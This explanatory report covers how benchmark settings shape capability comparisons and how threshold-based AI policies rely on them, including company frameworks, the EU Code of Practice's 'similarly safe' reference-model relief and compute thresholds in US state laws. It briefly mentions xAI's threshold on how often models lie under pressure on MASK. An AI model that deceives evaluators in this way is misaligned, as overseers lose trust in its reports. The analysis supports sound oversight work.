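# Reliability of self-reported capability comparisons for threshold-based AI policy

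## Benchmark scores, the settings behind them and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and AI developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. When a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new language model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of its predecessor and competitors' models. A score is self-reported if it comes from the model's developer and independent if it comes from anyone else.

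Customers and researchers were once the main readers of tables comparing models' benchmark scores. Companies' safety commitments and some laws may now require a developer to test further, add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a certain level of capability. A comparison that began as advertising can therefore affect what a company must do, so it matters how the developer produced the scores.

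### One question, from prompt to score

MMLU is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and general knowledge. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert uses the example of a question that asks for US economic output per person in 1850, in 2011 prices. The options, labelled A to D, are about $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000. Suppose the answer key gives B. A language model receives text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so someone has to write the question as a prompt and mark the continuation right or wrong.

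Prompt wording varies even between implementations of the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four public code libraries present the questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. One library ends its prompt with a request to think step by step. Another also prescribes the exact form of the last line, and a third asks only for the letter. Their default temperatures, which control how random the choice of each token is, range from 0 to 1. The benchmark leaves these choices open, so none of them is a mistake. Some formatting choices are as small as a single space. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, puts a space before each answer letter so that the letter in the list of options and the letter in the model's answer are the same token.

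A prompt may also contain worked examples, which are other questions with their answers filled in. The number of examples is called the shot count. After the first stage of training, models have learned only to continue text, so they need examples to pick up the pattern. Lambert gives the customary number as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later training teaches models to follow instructions directly, and by early 2025 prompts without examples, called zero-shot prompts, had become the norm for models with that training. A five-shot score from an old report and a zero-shot score from a new one therefore come from different tests, even though the benchmark has the same name. Two five-shot scores can also differ. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that reordering the same five examples changed one model's MMLU result.

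The examples can show only answers or also the steps that lead to them. Showing the steps raised scores on mathematics and reasoning, and testers soon found that asking the model to think step by step had much the same effect. Newer models write out such steps unprompted, and their developers offer a reasoning effort setting that governs how much the model writes before it answers. These settings have no common unit. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a test report from a company that benchmarks models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the company's combined index, each at its highest setting. The Google model wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and the OpenAI model 27,000, so the two are tied only if token use is ignored. Testers also limit the length of the output, and a model that reaches the limit before choosing an answer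 gets no credit, even if its reasoning was leading to the correct one.

Then there is the number of attempts. Say the model answers the question about 1850 ten times and gives B four times and each of the other letters twice. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 40%. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts is right. For *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* are correct, Lambert gives the usual estimate for one question as

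pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. Here it is 6/252, so pass@5 is about 98%. Under majority vote the most frequent answer counts, B wins, and the question scores as fully correct. If the six wrong answers had all been A, the vote would have gone to A and the question would have scored zero, with pass@1 and pass@5 unchanged. A best-of-k result depends on yet another component, a procedure that picks one of the k attempts for grading. Multiple-choice tests are especially kind to repeated attempts: blind guessing among four options yields a pass@8 of 90%.

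A search engine would nearly answer the question about 1850, so allowing tools changes what the test measures. A model with search might also find the benchmark's answers online, and Google blocked sites that might host them in one such test for this reason. Tools are part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which also sets its prompts, memory and answer format. For a multiple-choice question, the harness may be a few lines of code. For a task such as repairing a fault in a large program, it is a loop that runs the model's commands, returns the results, selects which earlier material the model can still see and ends the attempt after some time. Epoch AI, which calls this software a scaffold, considers it the largest single influence on scores in tests of that sort. Lambert adds that developers train their leading models in their own harnesses, so testing a model in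 a different one understates what it can do.

The last setting is the grading method. One method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters, with no written answer. Another lets the model write an answer and extracts a letter from it by a fixed rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that wrongly formatted answers are typically marked incorrect. This would apply to a model that writes that the figure was roughly three thousand dollars when the rule looks for "Answer: B". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model failed to follow the format or did not know the answer. A second language model often grades long, open-ended answers, and the choice of that model is another setting.

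The published score is the average over all questions after all these choices. Verma suggests reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", meaning that this model produced this number under this prompt, harness and grader. Those settings can change the score by anything from a fraction of a point to tens of points.

### Where the baseline's number comes from

A score of 77% means little alone, so reports compare it with the score of an older or rival model, called the baseline. The developer knows how it tested its own model. For the baseline, it can test the other model itself, copy the score reported by that model's developer, or take a score from a leaderboard, a public ranking that a third party maintains.

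Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) combines scores from several sources. For other companies' models, it uses the provider's self-reported scores by default. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, come from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. Google found no published figures for several science olympiads and the Codeforces programming contests, so it ran the competing models through their developers' public interfaces. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses on two olympiads and GPT-5.2 timed out on Codeforces, and Google left those results out. The comparison with Google's own earlier model also mixes sources. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the score for Gemini 3 Pro Preview comes from Scale AI's leaderboard, and the score for Deep Think comes from Google's own run.

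A developer that reruns the baseline controls both sides of the comparison, but its staff know their own model best and have more reason to coax a good result out of it than out of a competitor's. An empty response may also come from a connection fault and reveal nothing about the model. Copying a published score avoids the uneven effort, since the rival's developer presumably tried to do well, but the two numbers then come from different tests. In Google's document, for example, the company used the best available result where a rival had published none at its highest reasoning setting. A leaderboard may treat all its entries alike, but that consistency is lost when someone compares an entry with a score from their own laboratory.

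A score that is independent in the sense above can still come from a party with a stake in the result. Google's measurement of GPT-5.2 is independent because OpenAI did not produce it, but Google competes directly with OpenAI.

### Best performance and equal conditions

Benchmark scores are used both to estimate the best a model can do and to find out which of two models is stronger on the same test. Epoch AI recommends different set-ups for these purposes. A plain standard harness, the same for every model, is usually enough to compare models on tasks where they act on their own. To find out what the most advanced systems can do, the tester needs leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

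Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The gap between them represents the effect of work on the harness, tools and prompts. A test of best performance needs high elicitation and may reasonably use a different harness for each model. Success in such a test shows that the model has the ability, but how informative a failure is depends on how serious the testers' effort was.

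A like-for-like comparison tests every model under the same conditions, giving up some performance to make the comparison fair. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one that uses the same prompting strategy for all models, gives no worked examples, scores first attempts as a general rule, and runs a set of simulated office projects in a common harness. It makes exceptions for temperature, which follows the developer's recommendation where one exists, and for output length, since a reasoning model may write as much as its developer allows. These exceptions seem sensible, because the same temperature could suit one model and impair another. But they show that "the same conditions" can mean either identical settings or settings that suit each model equally well, so whoever runs the comparison has to choose between them.

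In a hypothetical example, an older model (A) and a newer model (B) each take the same programming benchmark twice.

| | Plain shared harness | Developer's own tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 71% |
| Model B | 66% | 78% |

Both 62% and 71% are correct scores for model A. The left column compares the models under equal conditions, and B leads by 4 points. The right column is closer to what each model can do at its best, and B leads by 7 points. A comparison that takes one number from each column is misleading.

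### Kinds of threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability at which a duty, safeguard or pause applies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a company typically names in advance an ability that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

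A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper that defends the approach, argues that training compute can be quantified, measured early and verified by outsiders. Unlike a benchmark score, it does not depend on a prompt, harness or grader. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning counterpart o1, which scored 48% and 77% on GPQA Diamond although getting from one to the other took little additional computation. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each needed fewer than 10^26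 operations, including models that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and not as a measure of risk.

Under that arrangement, a model below the line may never reach the capability test. A compute-agnostic threshold is a capability threshold that applies regardless of how much computation went into training. One example would be a rule requiring safeguards for any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. A recent proposal takes a similar approach without relying on benchmarks. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based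 partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first training stage. Laboratories would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Without compute as a filter, more depends on measuring ability well, and one convenient way to judge a new model is to compare it with a reference model that has already been assessed. Suppose model A in the table is the reference model, and a rule requires a fresh assessment only for models more capable than A. Model B scores higher than A in both columns, so it needs one. But if an evaluator tests B in the plain harness and copies A's score from A's developer, the report will show 66% for B against 71% for A, and B will escape assessment. A launch announcement that compares B's 78% with A's 62% will show a lead of 16 points, more than double the gap in either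 column. Both distortions can occur even when all four scores are reported honestly. A regulator could allow for such errors by acting some distance below the threshold, called a safety margin, but would need to know how large the errors get to set its width. Policymakers therefore need to know how often published comparisons mix columns like this, and whether a rule that depends on them can still lead to the right decision.

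## How safety commitments and laws use capability comparisons

A rule can depend on how a model's benchmark score compares with a fixed threshold or with the score of a model that someone has already assessed. It can also take effect when scores start to rise faster. In many company commitments, executives weigh these comparisons together with experiments, expert opinion and other evidence, so no single comparison is decisive. A faulty comparison can do more damage where a rule relies only on two scores, because a result that is five points too low can exempt a model outright. An executive who also reads reports from people who tried to misuse the model is more likely to notice the error.

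### Company commitments

Most company policies go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models came to them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments prescribe no benchmark, so each company chooses how to measure its models as well as where to set its thresholds. It may define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place, and it assesses its own models, taking outside evaluations into account where appropriate.

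Few companies chose a benchmark score as their threshold. Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, said in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 that a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, would trigger a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 sets a similar threshold for conduct, allowing release only if a model lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. Anyone with access to the model can check such a threshold, but the result depends on the test settings. LiveCodeBench also gains new problems over time, so whether a model scores above 50% can depend on which months of problems the tester includes.

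The larger developers describe dangerous abilities in words. The usual example is helping novices with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to test for this, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Comparing groups of people is far more expensive than running a benchmark, so companies use cheaper tests to decide when to investigate further. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set low enough to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level. Similarly, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, automated tests with preset indicator scores can lead to closer study. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and makes a recommendation, and the company's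 leadership decides.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its versions from October 2024 to May 2025, used a preliminary assessment to determine whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. The first criterion was an improvement on automated tests in risky fields equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. The second was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other work to draw out abilities. A model that met neither criterion could skip the comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran the tests, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. Since both models belonged to Anthropic, a like-for-like comparison was at least possible. The second criterion did not depend on test scores, so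 it also gave some protection against a misleadingly low score.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. To use such a clause, a company has to judge a competitor's model, and it may know little about that model beyond the published scores and what it can test through a public interface.

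Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for the pace of AI progress. The company estimated that the effective compute of the most capable models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth within one year, or 35 × 35, which the company rounded to a thousandfold. No benchmark measures this directly, and it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic covered the subject in a risk report of February 2026. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and their risks, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic later gave METR extensive access for a separate study, but then redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative,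 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not retrace the reasoning behind them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying this relative definition requires comparing models, and a model that never changes could stop meeting it because others have overtaken it.

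The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach in the market. The annex sets a figure for reach, 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but no benchmark score, so the Commission considers scores alongside the other criteria.

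A provider above the threshold thus has a reason to show the Commission low scores, and a provider below it has little reason to point out high ones. Advertising creates the opposite incentive, because a company can hardly tell customers that its model equals the best on the market and tell the Commission that it does not. A launch table that flatters a model may be more useful to a regulator than one the developer prepared for the regulator, provided the regulator knows which settings produced the scores.

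The detailed rules for models in this category are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers can follow the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they have complied. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, each provider defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must refer to capabilities and be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which requires forecasting from a trend. When it then decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for sources of error such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for how accurate similar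 assessments have been in the past.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code relieves a provider of some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This is sensible because developers release many variants of their models, and fully examining a slightly weaker one would probably reveal little. According to the chapter's recitals, providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. But the relief depends on the provider's own comparison of benchmark scores.

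The provider first chooses the reference model. A model can be used if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or if it came later but has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The experts who drafted the chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. All three meet the date condition, which doesn't require an assessment under the Code.

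The provider must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes such visibility for the provider's own models and for any model about which the provider has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. Among other developers' models, open ones are the most likely to qualify because anyone can download their parameters, but the provider may also need information about how the developer trained and safeguarded them.

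This restriction makes sense because models with equal scores can pose different risks. One model may deceive its users more often or lose its safeguards more easily than another with the same results in biology and programming, and a published table of scores would not show the difference. The restriction also removes much of the problem with copied scores, because a provider that has both models can run them in one harness with the same prompts and the same effort, instead of taking the reference model's score from a report whose settings it does not know.

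The new model's benchmark scores must then all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be light-weight and at least state of the art, and they must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question. The Code does not list benchmarks, so the provider chooses them. Since a single higher score can defeat the claim, leaving out a benchmark can make the test easier to pass. Suppose a new model scores higher than the reference model only on a test of laboratory virology. It passes if the provider did not include that test. It may also pass if the provider included the test but considers the gain minor, because the Code allows providers to disregard small increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

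The two allowances for error have opposite effects. The negligible margin favours the new model. If the reference model scored 62%, a result of 62.3% might still count as equal. But the Code also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. With a safety margin of three points, the new model would have to score 59% or less. The Code gives no figure for either allowance and does not explain how they combine, so a cautious provider and a lenient one could each cite the text to support opposite conclusions from the same scores.

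It is also unclear how similar the test conditions for the two models must be. The Code requires evaluations with state-of-the-art elicitation and high scientific rigour, and its examples of rigour include controlling for confounding variables. A difference in harness is one such variable, so the drafters seem to have intended a like-for-like comparison. However, the appendix on reference models does not expressly require the provider to retest both models under the same conditions. Reusing an old score for the reference model will often be harmless, since elicitation improves over time and the old score probably understates what that model could do today. The new model then looks stronger by comparison and is less likely to get the relief. Reuse is dangerous when the reference model's score comes from a carefully tuned harness and the new model's score comes from a plain one, because the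 new model then looks weaker by comparison.

Passing the benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as "similarly safe". The provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm, and there must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The finding applies to one risk at a time. The Code names four that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could be "similarly safe" for manipulation and still face the full requirements for cyberattacks. The comparison covers only one version of each model, and a version that refuses dangerous requests may score lower than the same model without those refusals.

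These are the duties that fall away:

| Duty under the Code | Effect of a "similarly safe or safer" finding |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation during the full risk assessment | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months for the provider's most capable models | Not required if the finding covers every identified risk |
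| Published summary of the model report | Not required |

The loss of external evaluators deserves the most attention because an outside team would be well placed to notice if a provider had tested its new model with too little effort or left out an inconvenient benchmark. Under the Code, whether such a team examines the model depends on the provider's own comparison. If poor elicitation lowers the model's scores enough to qualify it for the exemption, a chance to discover the error is also lost. The Code also exempts providers that search for qualified evaluators and find none, but they must account for the added uncertainty when they assess the risk. The exemption based on scores has no such requirement, apart from the safety margin in the comparison itself.

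The AI Office can still check the comparison to some extent. The provider's report must justify the choice of reference model and the claim of similarity. It must also describe how the provider ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped. These provisions allow a careful official to reconstruct the comparison, but only after the provider has made it, and generally without an outside test to check it against.

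Small increases might also add up over several generations of models. Suppose model B scores one point more than reference model A, and the provider disregards the difference as minor. B goes through its assessment without external evaluators, the AI Office receives the report, and B becomes the reference for model C, which scores another point higher. The Code requires a reference model that entered the market after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment. This could be read as excluding models that were exempt from external evaluation, but the text is unclear. If providers had to compare each new model with the last one that external evaluators tested, the comparison would include the accumulated increase.

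The Code contains one more comparison, with far fewer conditions. A provider need not follow the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little from a model weaker than one that is free. But the clause specifies no benchmarks or margin, and it does not settle whether a model counts as inferior if it is worse than the downloadable model at mathematics but better at finding software vulnerabilities. The provider can download the open model and test it, so it has no good reason to copy a published score instead.

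### Compute definitions in American state laws

The American state laws leave even more of the measuring of capability to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Its most demanding duties apply to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, as 机器之心 reports. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 also had a provision for models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation that can transfer much of a large model's ability at low cost. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think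 tank, adds Illinois as the third state with such a law and describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law currently covers developers largely on the basis of a single compute threshold, and capability becomes relevant only once a developer is covered. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses those thresholds and runs or commissions the tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The report also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions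 that will shape how the law works.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations, which shows how many models a threshold at that level can miss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan made the same statement in his post on training loss and attributed the low figure to rapid progress in algorithms. The figure covers later training as well as the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. California counts both, so even its broad definition seems to leave these models out.

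Given its revenue, Anthropic is still covered by the law if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOPs. But duties tied to individual frontier models, such as publishing a report when a new one is released, do not apply to a capable model below that threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that Anthropic's McCandlish said reliance on 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

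### Compute as a first filter

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, but he considers that acceptable.

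A lower threshold, however, covers more companies. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and the investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies truly at the frontier. The drafters of the EU chapter, who wrote it assuming it would cover between 5 and 15 providers, also warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, up from a handful when the Act passed.

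Both complaints can be right. As hardware becomes cheaper, more developers can afford a given amount of compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models far from the frontier. As training methods improve, a given ability needs less compute, so the same threshold also begins to miss models at the frontier. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The problem comes from using compute as a proxy, so a better threshold would solve it only for a while.

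How urgent it is depends on how much training compute the strongest models require. Kaplan's statement concerned "most" of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in backslashN's thread that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. His rough calculation was that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a model of the same ability would now need 10^26, and a stronger one would need more. These inputs are guesses. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest training runs, a compute threshold will still catch each of them when it first appears, but it will miss models that reach the same level a year or two later with less compute.

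Kaplan expects even the first part to become doubtful. According to 机器之心, he argued that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company's total computing power may therefore remain informative after the size of a single run stops being so. backslashN was more pessimistic about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

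These arguments support thresholds that don't depend on compute. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI accelerates research, and the EU drafters asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on factors other than computation. Such a threshold would not need revision each time training became cheaper. It would also stop developers from avoiding duties by splitting their work into several smaller runs or distilling a large model into a small one.

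The main argument for keeping compute thresholds is administrative. Unlike compute, capability can be measured only once a model exists, and someone has to test it. Without compute as a first filter, every developer would need to show that its model was below the capability threshold, including small companies with no experience testing for biological or cyber risks. Many would presumably run a few public benchmarks and compare the results with published scores for a well-known model. That would give the weakest kind of comparison a legal role it does not have today.

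A compute threshold can be wrong and still be hard to manipulate. A developer that wants to stay below 10^26 operations has to train with less computation or misstate the amount, and training records could expose a false figure. To stay below a capability threshold, the developer may only need to test the model with a plain harness, a short output limit and a single attempt, all of which are defensible settings.

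A law can use both compute and capability. The EU already does, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP and a power to designate models below it. A state could keep 10^26 FLOP as an automatic trigger and add a second trigger for models that match an already regulated model on specified tests. It could also attach duties to the developer, so that a company with one model above the threshold would owe the same reports for its other capable models. Developer-level duties would cover the Claude models in Kaplan's statement if Anthropic has at least one model above the threshold, and regulators would not need to compare scores to decide which companies are covered. These duties would not cover a new company whose first strong model used too little compute to reach the threshold, so covering that company would require measuring capability.

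## Audits of published gains in information retrieval

Since at least 2009, researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have audited the comparisons in their own literature to see whether a long series of reported gains had added up to better search. In the papers they audited, as in AI developers' reports, the people who built the new system also chose the baseline.

A retrieval system takes a query and ranks documents by how well they answer it. Researchers compare systems on test collections, each with a fixed set of documents, search topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Many collections come from the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), a series of evaluations in which many teams run their systems on the same material. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reproduces one topic, on how often black bears attack people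 and why. Suppose a collection holds two relevant documents on this topic, and a system ranks them first and fourth. Precision, the share of results so far that are relevant, is 1 at the first document and 0.5 at the fourth, so the system's average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its overall score is the mean of its average precision across all topics, and researchers call a difference of 0.01 a point.

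### Gains that did not accumulate

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected scores reported on TREC collections at the SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008) conferences. The companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), counted 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about the quality of results. For each paper, Armstrong and colleagues recorded the scores of the baseline and the new system and compared both with the official runs, the rankings that teams had submitted to TREC when the collection was new.

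Armstrong and colleagues found no upward trend in scores for ordinary search. Many results from 2008 fell below the median official run of a decade earlier, and only three papers contained a score above the best automatic run for their collection. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, beat all but four of the results published on one collection since its release in 2005. The best of many official runs may owe something to luck, but Armstrong and colleagues reply that later researchers had years of hindsight that the TREC teams lacked. Scores did rise on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, which shows that the method could detect progress.

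An invented example shows how a field can make no progress without anyone publishing a false number. The best system on a collection scores 0.33 in 1999, and four teams later report improvements.

| Year | Team's baseline | New system | Reported gain | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 2003 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 2005 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
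| 2007 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Every team has improved on its own baseline, and the gains sum to 14 points, but the best score is the same as in 1999. Adding the four techniques to the best system might not help either. Perhaps the 2001 technique adds synonyms to the query, so that a search for cars also finds documents about automobiles, and the 2003 technique learns related words from the first few results. Both would find many of the same documents, which the best system may find already. If a policy that responds to the pace of progress added up the reported gains, it would count 14 points of progress even though the best systems had not improved.

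Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the survey's graphs mix queries of different lengths. Many papers used only a topic's short title, whereas the best official run had often used the full description. The published results look better when compared with the best title-only run, and on two collections most of them beat it. Weak baselines were still common, but the claim that search had not improved at all is less well supported than many later authors assumed.

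Armstrong, Moffat and Webber tested whether retrieval had improved by running five public search systems, in seventeen configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005, rather than relying on published papers. Raw scores from different years are not comparable because topics vary in difficulty, so they used the same systems as a baseline for each year's official runs. Relative to that baseline, neither the median run nor the best runs had improved overall.

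Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether a gain over a weak baseline carries over to a strong one. They took 71 official runs from TREC's web search evaluations and applied techniques for diversifying results, which try to cover several aspects of a query. One of the most favourable versions, which used TREC's own list of those aspects, significantly improved 95% of the weak runs but only 10% of the strong ones. Another technique, which took its aspects from a public web directory, improved 26% of the weak runs and made 60% of the strong ones significantly worse. There were only ten strong runs, so these percentages are rough. The strong runs could still have been improved, because an ideal reordering of the documents would have scored well above what the techniques achieved.

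### Neural ranking before and after BERT

In the 2010s, researchers began to rank documents with neural networks that learn how well a text matches a query. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, argued that many of the reported gains came from comparisons with weak baselines, at least where researchers had no large logs of user behaviour to train on. Lin ran older methods on Robust04, the collection used in two recent papers that Lin did not name. It has about 250 topics and half a million documents. The main baseline combined two older methods, BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for length. RM3 then adds words from the top results to the query and searches again.

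The best neural system in the first paper had an average precision of 0.2971, and Lin's tuned baseline reached 0.2973. In the second paper, the best neural system scored 0.272 against 0.299 for Lin's baseline, though the paper's main experiments used another collection. The second paper described its own baselines as very strong, but its plain BM25 scored 0.238, while Lin got 0.253 from nominally the same method. Lin attributed such differences partly to small undocumented choices, such as how the software splits text into words, but mostly to tuning. He did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but researchers have little reason to spend weeks improving a baseline when each improvement shrinks the gain they can report.

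Two papers are weak evidence about a whole literature, so Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) surveyed papers from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on Robust04 in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They could extract average precision from 109 papers, 18 of which used neural methods.

| Finding | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median official run (0.258) | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
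| Best result below the median official run | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below RM3 with default settings | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best official run from 2004, which scored 0.333. A non-neural method achieved the highest score, 0.3686, in 2009.

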